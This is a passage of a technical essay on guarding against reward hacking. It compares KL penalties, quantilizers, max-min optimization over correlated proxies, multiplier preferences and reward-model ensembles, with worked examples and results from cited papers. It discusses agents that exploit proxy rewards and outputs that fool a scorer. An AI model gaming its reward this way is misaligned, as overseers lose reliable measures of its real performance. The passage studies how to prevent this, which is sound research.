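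Not every form of occupancy penalty did better. With a chi-squared penalty that compared only the states visited, not the actions, the trained policy scored −2.18 thousand in traffic, barely above the base policy. In language-model training, where the two kinds of penalty coincide, chi-squared reached a true reward of 16.94, slightly above the 16.81 for KL. The KL runs were less reliable. In one of the five, a separate language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's only 12% of the time. The lowest rate in any chi-squared run was 52%.

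All these figures are for the best penalty strength tried, so they are better evidence that a good setting exists than that designers would find it.

### The exact worst case

The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a valid lower bound, but the worst reward in the ambiguity set may not be that bad. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact minimum over all r-correlated rewards. In standard deviations of the true reward, the smallest possible gain over the base policy is

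r × x − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − x²).

The adversary has to make the true reward follow the proxy to the extent that r requires, so the agent keeps r times its proxy gain. The adversary can turn the rest of the true reward against the agent, but only where the density ratio departs from a straight-line function of the proxy, a departure of size √(χ² − x²). For the 0.2-quantilizer with r = 0.8, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.51 under the earlier bound to 0.58 under the exact minimum. The two are positive for exactly the same policies, so the new formula doesn't rule out reward hacking in more cases, but it does change which policy has the best guarantee.

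Liu and colleagues trained agents to maximize the exact minimum and compared them with agents trained by ORPO. They also trained the network that estimates density ratios for longer, because ORPO agents still sometimes visited state-action pairs that the base policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. The worst cases below leave out such pairs:

| Environment | True reward, base | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
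|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min agents had better worst cases in all five environments and earned more true reward than the base policy in each, but ORPO earned more true reward than they did in three. Optimizing for the worst r-correlated reward can therefore reduce the true reward an agent earns when the actual reward is not that worst case.

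The negative worst cases are more troubling, because the formula measures gains over the base policy, so the base policy's own worst case is exactly zero. Copying the base policy would therefore have scored better in every environment on the criterion the max-min agents were trained to maximize. Training evidently stopped well short of the best policy. None of the max-min agents hacked the rewards used in the test, but the theorem did not rule out reward hacking by any of them.

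Liu and colleagues got more useful guarantees from a smaller ambiguity set, which contained only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. Agents trained against the worst reward in this set had guaranteed gains of 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. But the true rewards used features that the proxies lacked: commute time and political cost. When the researchers recalculated the worst case with the true reward's features, the gains became losses of 0.12 and 0.17.

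## Ambiguity about rewards and ambiguity about the world

The adversaries in the previous sections change only rewards, so the agent knows what its actions will do but is unsure how good the results are. The agent could also have the wrong model of the world, for example if a medicine works less often than the trials suggested. Economists guard against this kind of error with multiplier preferences. Their formula also contains a KL divergence, but with the opposite sign from the one in KL-regularized optimization.

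### Multiplier preferences

Economists use the word "act" for an option whose result depends on an unknown state of the world. Suppose a person has a best guess P about the probabilities of the states but doesn't fully trust it. Hansen and Sargent proposed valuing each act by

V = the minimum over Q of { E_Q[u] + θ KL(Q‖P) },

where u is the act's utility in each state and Q can be any probability distribution over the states. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes an imagined opponent, Nature, who picks Q to lower the person's expected utility but incurs a cost for moving away from P. A high θ makes distortions expensive, so it expresses trust in P. When θ is infinite, the rule is ordinary expected utility. As θ falls towards zero, V falls towards the act's worst result.

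The calculation that gave the KL agent's best distribution also solves this problem once the signs are reversed. Nature multiplies each state's probability by exp(−u/θ), which makes bad states more likely, and rescales. The value is then

V = −θ ln E_P[exp(−u/θ)].

A person is offered a bet on Ellsberg's urn B that pays $100 if they win, and their best guess is that half the balls are black. If utility is in dollars and θ is $100, Nature lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 27%. The expected winnings fall to $27, Nature's penalty adds back $11, and the bet is worth $38. The same bet on urn A is still worth $50, because the person knows its odds and Nature can't distort them. Maxmin expected utility made the bet on urn B worth $0 or $40, depending on which mixtures the person could rule out. With multiplier preferences, the person doesn't rule out any mixture but takes extreme ones less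 seriously.

*Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (Christensen, 2019) studied the same rule for choices over time. In that setting, the worst-case model gives extra weight to events that lower the value of everything still to come. In an application to consumption growth, this model gave much more weight to very low growth when the economy was already doing badly.

### The change of sign

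A KL-regularized agent chooses a distribution p over its own actions to maximize E_p[U] − β KL(p‖γ), where the KL term penalizes moving p away from γ. Under multiplier preferences, Nature chooses the distribution, which describes the world, and incurs a penalty for moving it away from P.

The four-action example can illustrate both rules. In the usual reading, the rows are actions and γ is the base distribution. Now suppose instead that the rows are four states of the world, that γ gives their probabilities, and that U is what a single act pays in each state. With β = θ = 1, the agent and Nature shift the same distribution in opposite directions:

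| | U | Original γ | Agent's choice | Nature's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine | 0 | 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.786 |
| Careful | 1 | 0.30 | 0.194 | 0.173 |
| Clever | 2 | 0.19 | 0.334 | 0.040 |
| Bizarre | 5 | 0.01 | 0.353 | 0.0001 |
| Average of U | | 0.73 | 2.63 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence from γ | | 0 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| Value | | 0.73 | 1.44 | 0.45 |

The agent's value of 1.44 is a soft maximum, equal to the average of U minus the KL penalty. It is above the mean of 0.73 because the agent moves towards high payoffs, but only as far as the gain outweighs the penalty. The robust value of 0.45 is the average of U plus the KL penalty, and it is below the mean because Nature moves towards low payoffs. At a strength of 10, the two values are 0.77 and 0.69, close to the mean.

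The soft maximum is also a worst-case value, but only over changes to the rewards of actions. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, describes the two formulas as the optimistic and pessimistic forms of one identity. Reversing the sign of every payoff and of the result turns one formula into the other. Hashidate notes that the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy applied the optimistic formula to beliefs about the world to model wishful thinking. Shifting probability towards high payoffs is sensible when choosing one's own actions, but it is self-deception when the probabilities are of events outside one's control.

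### Risky actions

When an action's outcome is uncertain, U(a) is its expected proxy utility, so a KL-regularized agent ignores how much the outcomes vary. Suppose there are two actions, each with a base probability of one half. Safe always yields 1, and Gamble yields 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have U = 1, so the agent takes each half the time, whatever β is. It would do the same if Gamble yielded −9 or 11 with equal probability.

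An agent with multiplier preferences and θ = 1 always takes Safe. It values Gamble at −ln(0.5 + 0.5 × exp(−2)) = 0.57, and the version with rewards of −9 or 11 at −8.31. It would still take Safe however large Gamble's higher reward was, because it never values an even chance of that reward or nothing at more than ln 2, or 0.69. If the higher reward were 10, the KL agent with β = 1 would take Gamble 98% of the time.

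Ignoring risk is reasonable if the agent knows the odds and utility already measures how much each outcome matters, but less so if the odds come from a doubtful model. Multiplier preferences have the opposite weakness, because they don't include a base distribution over actions. If each action in the four-action example yields its proxy utility with certainty, a multiplier agent always takes Bizarre, because distorting the probabilities of the states doesn't affect a payoff that is the same in every state. Multiplier preferences therefore give no protection against a faulty proxy unless designers include the proxy's possible errors among the states, as they do when they use several uncertain reward models.

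Designers can use both rules by replacing each action's U with its robust value and then applying the KL penalty to the agent's choice. With both strengths at 1, the agent takes the original Gamble 39% of the time.

*InFlow* (Affognon, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a method for deciding how much water to release from a reservoir when future inflow is uncertain. A KL term on the releases smooths the calculation, and its strength falls to zero as the calculation proceeds. A separate KL term lets Nature distort the probabilities of future inflows. In 3,000 simulated runs of a simplified reservoir, this second term raised the average cost by 4.6% but cut the average cost of the worst tenth of runs by 11.2%. When dry-season inflow was 40% lower than the planner's model predicted, the second term made no detectable difference to the average cost and cut the average cost of the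 worst tenth by 11.5%.

### Variational preferences and Strzalecki's axioms

Nature's cost doesn't have to be a KL divergence. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, studied the wider class of variational preferences, which value an act by

the minimum over Q of { E_Q[u] + c(Q) }.

Here c is Nature's penalty for using Q, not the hidden cost of an action. It can be any convex function that satisfies a technical continuity condition and is zero for at least one Q. The utility function u represents the person's attitude to risk, and c represents their attitude to ambiguity. If the penalty is zero for every Q in some set and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin expected utility, which becomes ordinary expected utility when the set contains only P. A penalty of θ times the chi-squared divergence gives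 the mean utility minus its variance divided by 4θ, as long as no payoff exceeds the mean by 2θ or more.

Strzalecki identified the conditions that single out the KL cost. In this setting, an act gives a lottery with known odds in each state, and a person can mix two acts by randomizing between them. As in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the person's preferences must be complete and transitive and must satisfy uncertainty aversion. The other main conditions are:

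- If the person mixes two acts in the same proportion with a lottery that doesn't depend on the state, replacing that lottery with another such lottery doesn't change which mixture is better.
- Preferences don't jump when mixing proportions change gradually.
- An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
- The person is not indifferent between all acts.
- If two acts give the same results outside some event, it doesn't matter for the choice between them what those shared results are.

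The last condition is Savage's sure-thing principle. The other conditions together characterize variational preferences. Adding the sure-thing principle leaves exactly the multiplier preferences, provided at least three separate events matter to the person. With infinitely many states, the theorem also needs a technical continuity condition. The person's choices determine P uniquely. They also determine θ for a given scale of utility, and doubling every utility doubles θ.

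Together with the other conditions, the sure-thing principle implies that the person ranks acts by E_P[φ(u)] for some increasing function φ. The condition about replacing one lottery with another implies that adding the same utility in every state never changes the ranking. Among concave functions, only straight lines and negative exponentials −exp(−u/θ) give such a ranking, up to a change of scale. Ranking acts by the average of −exp(−u/θ) is the same as ranking them by V.

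This is a stronger argument for KL than the existence of a reward adversary, since every concave objective has one. But the axioms concern the penalty for distorting the world, so they don't show that designers should use KL to penalize an agent's departures from ordinary behaviour.

The sure-thing principle is also controversial. Another example in Ellsberg's 1961 paper has an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets just adds yellow as a winning colour to both bets in the first, so these preferences violate the principle if the states are the colours of the ball drawn. Multiplier preferences can be consistent with these choices only if the states are the possible contents of the urn, with known odds for the draw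 in each state.

### Distrust or risk aversion

Ranking acts by V is the same as maximizing the expected value of −exp(−u/θ) under P. This is ordinary expected utility with a more concave utility function. Strzalecki points out that if every act has a definite result in each state, you can't tell from a person's choices whether they distrust P or trust it fully and are more averse to risk.

Bets with known odds can distinguish the two explanations. The person with θ = $100 would pay $50 for the bet on urn A and $38 for the bet on urn B. Someone who trusts the even odds for both urns but has the utility function −exp(−x/100) for x dollars would pay $38 for either bet. Strzalecki suggests using the difference between such prices to measure θ.

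Because of the same equivalence, designers can easily make an agent robust to errors in its model by applying a curved function to its total utility. But this also makes the agent cautious about gambles whose odds it knows exactly, so it gives up expected utility even where its model has no error.

Multiplier preferences describe less well how people treat known odds. Laeven and Stadje (2026), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, note that all variational preferences reduce to expected utility when the odds are known, so they can't explain the choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. For example, many people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility rules this out because the second pair of options is the same as the first with both chances divided by four.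 Their theory instead lets people weight known probabilities unevenly. The difference may matter little to designers, who want an agent to choose well rather than to reproduce human habits.

### Several doubtful models

A person may have several models of the world and trust none of them completely. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) gave axioms for a decision maker who treats every available model as a simplified approximation. The decision maker could also doubt how much weight each model deserves.

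Hashidate studied a rule with a separate KL penalty for each kind of doubt. One penalty, of strength λ, applies to departures from any given model, and the other, of strength ξ, to departures from the person's weights on the models. If λ = ξ, the rule reduces exactly to a multiplier preference whose best guess is the weighted average of the models. The economists who introduced the two penalties had treated λ = ξ as a convenient special case, but Hashidate proved that it is the only case in which the two penalties amount to a single KL penalty.

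In Hashidate's example, an investor gives equal weight to two forecasts. Both give a normal year a 30% chance. One gives a boom a 50% chance and a crash 20%, while the other reverses those numbers. Suppose λ = 1 and ξ = 3, so the investor distrusts the forecasts more than the weights. Then no single θ reproduces the investor's valuations of both a claim that pays 1 in a normal year and a claim that pays 1 in a boom. The first valuation requires a θ of 1, because both forecasts give a normal year the same probability, and the second requires a θ of about 1.06.

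For small stakes, the apparent 1/θ is a weighted average of 1/λ and 1/ξ. The weight on 1/ξ is the share of the claim's variance that comes from differences in its expected payoff across the models. This share is zero for the normal-year claim and about 10% for the boom claim.

There is no general reason for λ and ξ to be equal, since doubting a forecast is different from doubting one's own judgment about which forecast to trust. When λ and ξ are equal, a person cares only about the average model, so disagreement between models doesn't make them more cautious. If both are $100, the bets on Ellsberg's two urns are each worth $38, and the preference for the known urn disappears. An agent with a single caution setting for all its doubts would likewise be no more cautious where its models disagree.

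### Robust Markov decision processes

The same ideas apply to an agent that takes many actions in a row. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent maximizes its reward under the worst transition probabilities in some set. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, considered a version in which Nature may use any transition probabilities but incurs a penalty for departing from the agent's model. When the penalty is θ times the KL divergence, the value of a state s satisfies

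V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) − dθ ln E[exp(−V(s′)/θ)] },

where r is the reward, d is the discount factor, and the average is over next states s′ under the agent's model. This is the multiplier formula again, applied to the value of the next state.

Zhang, Hu and Li proved that this robust problem has the same values as one in which the agent treats its model as correct but is averse to risk in its future value. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust Markov decision processes, describes an earlier correspondence for agents that care about the total cost of a whole run. In that 2012 result, Takayuki Osogami linked exponential utility over the total cost to a worst case with a KL penalty.

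The agent in the robust problem does not need to randomize. Tossing a coin helped with Ellsberg's urn because the same unknown urn determined the result of both bets. Here Nature distorts the consequences of each action separately, so mixing two actions only averages their worst cases and can't beat the better of the two. Guarding against errors about the world in this way therefore doesn't produce mild optimization, because the agent still chooses the action with the highest robust value.

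For large θ, the logarithmic term is approximately the average value of the next state minus its variance divided by 2θ. An error about what happens next matters only if the possible next states differ in value. Derman and colleagues' additional penalty for errors about the environment reflects this. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that this penalty applies to the value function instead of the policy.

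### From changed rewards to changed dynamics

In a single choice, a change in the world that lowers an action's average payoff has the same effect as a hidden cost. The KL agent's guarantee therefore covers the change if the resulting costs fit the adversary's budget. In the example with Safe and Gamble, the KL agent is guaranteed an average payoff of 1. Suppose Gamble's chance of yielding 2 is really 30%, which lowers its average payoff by 0.4. At β = 1, this cost fits the budget only if Safe is worth at least 0.68 more than assumed. If Safe is still worth 1, the agent averages 0.8, below the guaranteed 1.

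Over many steps, changed transition probabilities also take the agent to different states, so adjusting the reward of each action isn't enough. Eysenbach and Levine found conditions under which an entropy bonus still gives some protection. Rewards must be positive, the transitions must have finite entropy, and the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward than the one it is meant to earn. For a task with T steps and reward r, the training reward at each step is

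(1/T) ln r + the entropy of the next state.

Let J be the agent's total training score, including the entropy bonus. For all transition probabilities in a certain robust set, the agent's total of r plus the entropy bonus is at least T × exp(J).

The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily, which provides some of the caution about risk that a KL-regularized agent lacks. The entropy term favours states where the next step is unpredictable anyway, because these are harder for an adversary to exploit. Computing this term requires a good model of the environment, unless the randomness is the same everywhere, which makes the term constant. In that case, an agent trained on r itself also has a guarantee, but for the reward exp(T × r), up to a constant factor, rather than for r.

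The robust set has drawbacks too. It depends on the agent's policy, and Eysenbach and Levine leave open whether the protection extends to the KL limits standard in other work. Their measure of change is also not zero for unchanged transitions. With finitely many actions and states, it equals the logarithm of the product of the number of actions and the number of states at each step. Their formula for the size of the set reaches that amount only when both the policy and the transitions are uniform, so the training environment normally lies outside the set. This resembles the missing constant that Brekelmans and colleagues found in the result about rewards.

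The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Eysenbach and Levine trained simulated robots to insert a peg into a hole, then searched for the worst displacement of the hole. When the displacement was small, agents trained with and without the entropy bonus almost always succeeded. At 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the agent with the bonus succeeded, and beyond that both failed. The agent without the bonus always took the same route to the hole, while the other had learned many routes, some of which still worked after the hole moved. In a related test with random disturbances, only the agent with the largest entropy bonus withstood the larger ones.

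An agent with a KL penalty gets this benefit only if the base distribution γ is varied. For example, if people nearly always take the same route, a strong penalty keeps the agent on that route even after someone blocks it.

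## The Bayesian reading of KL-regularized fine-tuning

A KL-regularized agent's best distribution, p*, is found by multiplying each base probability by exp(U(a)/β) and rescaling. Bayes' rule likewise multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales to get a posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the KL penalty in language-model training is best understood as part of a Bayesian update of the model on evidence. Unlike the worst-case account, theirs needs no adversary. The two accounts lead to the same policy when the reward is known, but can lead to opposite policies when it is uncertain.

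### The derivation

Korbak and colleagues build on control as inference, a framework that Levine (2018) sets out in the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. The framework treats choosing an action as inferring which action was probably taken, given that it succeeded.

Let γ(a) be the prior probability of action a, and let U_max be the highest proxy utility of any action. Suppose action a succeeds with probability exp((U(a) − U_max)/β). Subtracting U_max keeps the exponential at or below 1, so it can be a probability. Bayes' rule then gives

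P(a | success) = γ(a) exp((U(a) − U_max)/β) / P(success).

The factor exp(−U_max/β) appears both above and below the line, so it cancels and leaves p*.

In the four-action example with β = 1, Routine succeeds with probability 0.7%, Careful with 1.8%, Clever with 5.0% and Bizarre with 100%. An action drawn from γ succeeds 2.8% of the time. Bizarre accounts for 35.3% of these successes, the same as the KL agent's probability of choosing it. An agent could therefore sample from p* by drawing actions from γ and keeping each with its success probability. It would need about 35 draws per action kept.

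That is too slow when successes are very rare, so developers train a model to approximate the posterior instead. For any distribution p, Jensen's inequality gives

ln P(success) ≥ (E_p[U] − U_max)/β − KL(p‖γ).

Statisticians call the right-hand side the evidence lower bound. Multiplying it by β and adding U_max gives the KL-regularized objective. The gap between the two sides is KL(p‖p*), so a higher objective value means p is closer to the posterior. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this to justify comparing training methods by their penalized scores.

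### Collapse to a single output

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it doesn't depend on reward errors or poor exploration. Even if the reward were perfect, a language model that always wrote the single best text would be a bad language model. They cite less fluent and less varied output in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, expected reward is the same however the policy divides probability among them. In practice, according to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained policies often settle on a narrow subset of these outputs.

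The posterior does not collapse completely because it assigns nonzero probability to every output that γ can produce. The penalty is therefore useful even when the proxy is exact, whereas under the worst-case reading it would then have no proxy error to guard against.

But the posterior can be very concentrated. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) gives the example of two outputs that are equally likely under γ and differ in reward by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common value, the higher-reward output is more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under p*. If two outputs have equal rewards, such as a common correct answer and a rare one, their relative probability is the same as under γ for any β.

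When the rarer of two outputs has the higher reward, β determines which is more likely under p*. Bizarre's proxy utility is 3 higher than Clever's, but Clever is 19 times as likely under γ. The two are equally likely under p* when β = 3/ln 19, or about 1.02, and Clever is more likely at any larger β.

Some loss of variety is desirable. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that a model's outputs become less varied when it stops giving wrong answers, even if its correct answers remain just as diverse. The paper proposes penalizing only changes in the distribution of correct answers.

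### Other ways to reach the posterior

Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of their reading is that it separates the choice of what distribution a model should have from the choice of how to approximate it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) describes a method that draws answers from γ, weights each by exp(U/β) and trains a model to imitate the weighted sample. This minimizes KL(p*‖p) instead of KL(p‖p*), but the target is still p*.

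Developers can also leave the model unchanged. In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran several copies of a fixed model in parallel on tasks such as online shopping. A separate network estimated each copy's future reward, and the method repeatedly dropped unpromising copies and duplicated promising ones. It outperformed prompting alone and, with enough computation, a standard reinforcement learning method. In theory, the copies approach a sample from p* as their number grows. But the researchers were interested in a single best run, so their results don't test how the posterior as a whole behaves.

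Korbak and colleagues also argue that rewards matter less than the target distribution. They say that maximizing reward without a divergence term degenerates, while some methods that minimize a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to aim for a distribution instead of a single best output. But p* is also the target in the game against an adversary, so the argument doesn't favour the Bayesian reading over the worst-case one.

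### Rewards as log-likelihoods

The derivation assumes that U(a)/β is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a probability. This is true in an example from Korbak and colleagues, where U is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1. The posterior is then γ's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

For most rewards, exp(U) isn't the probability that an answer is good. A reward model trained on comparisons usually predicts the odds that people prefer one answer to another, so a score that is higher by 1 corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. Rewards with no upper limit can't be log-probabilities.

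Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, works out when a KL-regularized update is exactly Bayesian and when it only resembles a Bayesian update. It is exactly Bayesian only if there is a single joint distribution over actions and some signal, such as a judge's verdict, and the agent chooses actions according to the conditional distribution given that signal. For a single choice, U(a)/β must then equal ln(P(a | signal)/P(a)), up to a constant shared by all actions.

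In the worst case, the adversary lowers each action's reward by β times this log ratio, so actions with stronger apparent evidence lose more reward. At β = 1, Bizarre's 3.56 is both the weight of evidence in its favour and the amount the adversary subtracts from its reward.

The exponential form is also a choice. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) notes that any increasing function with values between 0 and 1 could give the probability of success. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) says the exponential "seems like a peculiar and arbitrary choice" that people accept for mathematical convenience.

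We get a quantilizer instead if an action succeeds with certainty when its proxy utility is at least 2 and otherwise fails. Conditioning γ on success then gives Clever probability 0.95 and Bizarre 0.05, the same as the 0.2-quantilizer. Any agent whose density ratios are at most some limit R is a posterior, because we can set each action's success probability to its density ratio divided by R. Being a posterior is therefore no more distinctive than having an adversary, which every concave objective has. The argument for KL in particular depends on whether exp(U/β) is a believable likelihood.

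### The meaning of γ and β

In the Bayesian reading, γ is a prior over good outputs that encodes the model's information about language and the task before any training on rewards, whereas in the worst-case reading it indicates the region where designers have reason to trust the proxy.

The Bayesian and worst-case readings can favour different choices of γ. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on answers from one language model and later obtains a more capable language model. The new model is the better prior because its answers are more likely to be good. But the developer has checked the reward only on the old model's answers, so the worst-case reading favours keeping the old model as γ or collecting new comparisons.

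Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat γ as a model that predicts what text would appear in the world, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition it. They are unsure whether this is the best description of models trained on human feedback. They also warn that such a model can be conditioned only on observations, not on the facts behind them. A camera may show a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there or because a thief put a screen in front of the lens. Likewise, the posterior given a high proxy score includes both good outputs and outputs that fooled the scorer.

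The coefficient β sets how much a unit of reward counts as evidence. If U is the log-probability that one judge finds a text inoffensive, β = 1 conditions on that judge's approval, and β = 0.1 conditions on approval by ten independent judges with the same standards. A smaller β expresses more confidence in the evidence, which agrees with the worst-case reading, where a smaller β means that the designers expect smaller errors. But β = 1 has a special status only when the reward is a log-likelihood. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on such settings.

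### When the reward is uncertain

Suppose designers have a probability distribution over each response's reward, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a single effective reward to use in place of U.

If the designers extend the Bayesian derivation, they average the success probability over the possible rewards r. This is called marginalizing, and it gives

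effective reward = β ln E[exp(r/β)], which is μ + σ²/(2β) for a bell-shaped distribution.

The worst-case version applies the multiplier formula to beliefs about r, with β as the price of distorting them, and gives

effective reward = −β ln E[exp(−r/β)], which is μ − σ²/(2β) for a bell-shaped distribution.

Consider two responses that are equally likely under γ and have a mean reward of 1. Response A's reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and response B's has a standard deviation of 2. With β = 1:

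| Treatment of uncertainty | Effective reward of A | Effective reward of B | Probability of choosing B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marginalize | 1.125 | 3.000 | 87% |
| Use the mean | 1.000 | 1.000 | 50% |
| Worst case | 0.875 | −1.000 | 13% |

A smaller β widens the disagreement. At β = 0.5, the agent chooses B 99.94% of the time if it marginalizes and 0.06% of the time if it guards against the worst case.

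A normally distributed reward has no upper limit, so its exponential isn't strictly a probability, but the conflict remains when rewards are bounded. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Bizarre's true utility is 0 instead of 5. At β = 1, the agent chooses Bizarre 21.5% of the time if it marginalizes, 4.3% if it uses the mean of 2.5, and 0.7% if it guards against the worst case.

Marginalizing favours uncertain responses because it conditions on success, and a response with a widely spread reward is more likely to be excellent. Conditioning also changes the agent's beliefs about the reward, raising B's expected reward from 1 to 5 given that B succeeded, although the agent has learned nothing new about B. This is the same optimism as in Caplin and Leahy's model of wishful thinking.

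Bayesian reasoning does not require the bonus. A similar problem arises when an action's consequences are random, because conditioning on success makes good luck look more likely than it is. Levine solves this with variational inference that leaves the probabilities of the world unchanged and adjusts only the agent's choices. If designers likewise leave their beliefs about the reward unchanged, the effective reward is the mean, μ. Ordinary expected utility also gives μ, because the KL-regularized objective is linear in U. The bonus comes from treating the reward as a log-likelihood and then averaging that likelihood.

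The bonus is useful when an agent can learn from its mistakes. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) describes a problem in which one action always gives a reward of 1, another gives a fixed reward of either 2 or −2, and the rest give slightly less than 1. Suppose there are 100 actions, 98 of them give 0.999, and the agent thinks 2 and −2 are equally likely. The unknown action then has a 50% chance of being the best. An agent that uses mean rewards, a uniform γ and β = 0.1 takes it less than once in two million tries. An agent that marginalizes takes it 99% of the time, so it quickly learns the action's reward and can act on that afterwards. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018), which introduced this method, describes it as deliberately seeking risk where the agent lacks knowledge.

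Fine-tuning against a fixed reward model doesn't offer this opportunity. If the language model produces an uncertain answer, it gets another score from the same reward model, and a mistaken high score trains it to give similar answers. Optimism makes more sense when people will check the uncertain answers and retrain the reward model.

### Reward-model ensembles

Developers can estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance, where developers choose λ. The mean gives little protection against overestimated rewards, since one model's large overestimate can raise it. The minimum doesn't overestimate the reward as long as at least one model doesn't.

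Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules follow from the worst-case formula. As with multiplier preferences, the effective reward approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β falls to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula is exactly the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

For example, suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 3, and the other two give it −1. The mean is 2.2, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 2.56.

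| β | Worst-case formula | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |

At β = 0.25, the variance rule gives a value below every score in the ensemble, which no reweighting of the ten models could produce. Hahami and colleagues still recommend this rule as a default for small ensembles, because a few scores provide little information about the shape of a distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five models.

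Rules of this kind don't help when the models share a mistake. If all ten overrate a response by the same amount, the variance is zero and the effective reward is the mistaken score. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking but the models in an ensemble still shared faults.

### Two coefficients

Hahami and colleagues present λ = 1/(2β) as a principled default that leaves developers with one less number to tune. But this default uses the same β to restrain the agent in the policy's KL penalty and the adversary in the worst-case formula. They acknowledge that the two values need not be equal and set them equal for simplicity.

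If the adversary's coefficient is θ, the effective reward is μ − σ²/(2θ). When θ = β, a developer who distrusts the reward and raises β to keep the agent closer to γ also reduces the deduction for uncertainty. Another developer may choose a small β because γ is a poor guide to good answers. At θ = β = 0.1, response B's effective reward is 1 − 4/0.2 = −19, ten standard deviations below its mean, and a poor γ doesn't justify that much pessimism about the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* leaves λ for developers to choose, as do the variance penalties that *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) reviews. This requires more tuning, but it lets developers set the penalty for uncertainty without changing how close the agent stays to γ.

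### Could an experiment favour one reading?

When the reward is a known function, both readings prescribe p*, so no observation of an agent's behaviour can favour either. Korbak and colleagues note that their account doesn't yet explain why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training on human feedback. If scores under γ are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the formula for p* gives exactly this relation, with a gain of σ√(2KL). But the calculation uses only the formula, so it supports both readings equally. It also describes the best policies for different values of β, which a model needn't pass through during training.

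Researchers could instead test what each reading assumes. For the Bayesian reading, they could draw answers from γ, ask people which are acceptable, and check whether the acceptance rate is proportional to exp(U/β). For the worst-case reading, they could measure the proxy's errors with a more reliable judge and check whether they fall within the adversary's budget. A proxy could pass both tests or fail both.

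Another test would use a reward with no errors. If the KL penalty only protects against errors, it should then be useless. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) argues that the penalty lowers training accuracy but preserves variety and helps a model generalize, provided the base model is already capable. This suggests that the penalty can do more than protect against errors, which fits the idea of γ as a source of knowledge. A defender of the worst-case reading could reply that training accuracy was itself a proxy for performance on new problems.

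Behaviour differs most clearly when the reward is uncertain. Researchers could train three agents, which add σ²/(2β), ignore it or subtract it, and compare their true rewards. The evidence favours subtracting this term when the reward model is fixed and adding it when an agent can explore and learn. The test would show which treatment works better in a given setting, but a developer could subtract the term and still regard p* as a posterior.

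## The reading as a cost of processing information

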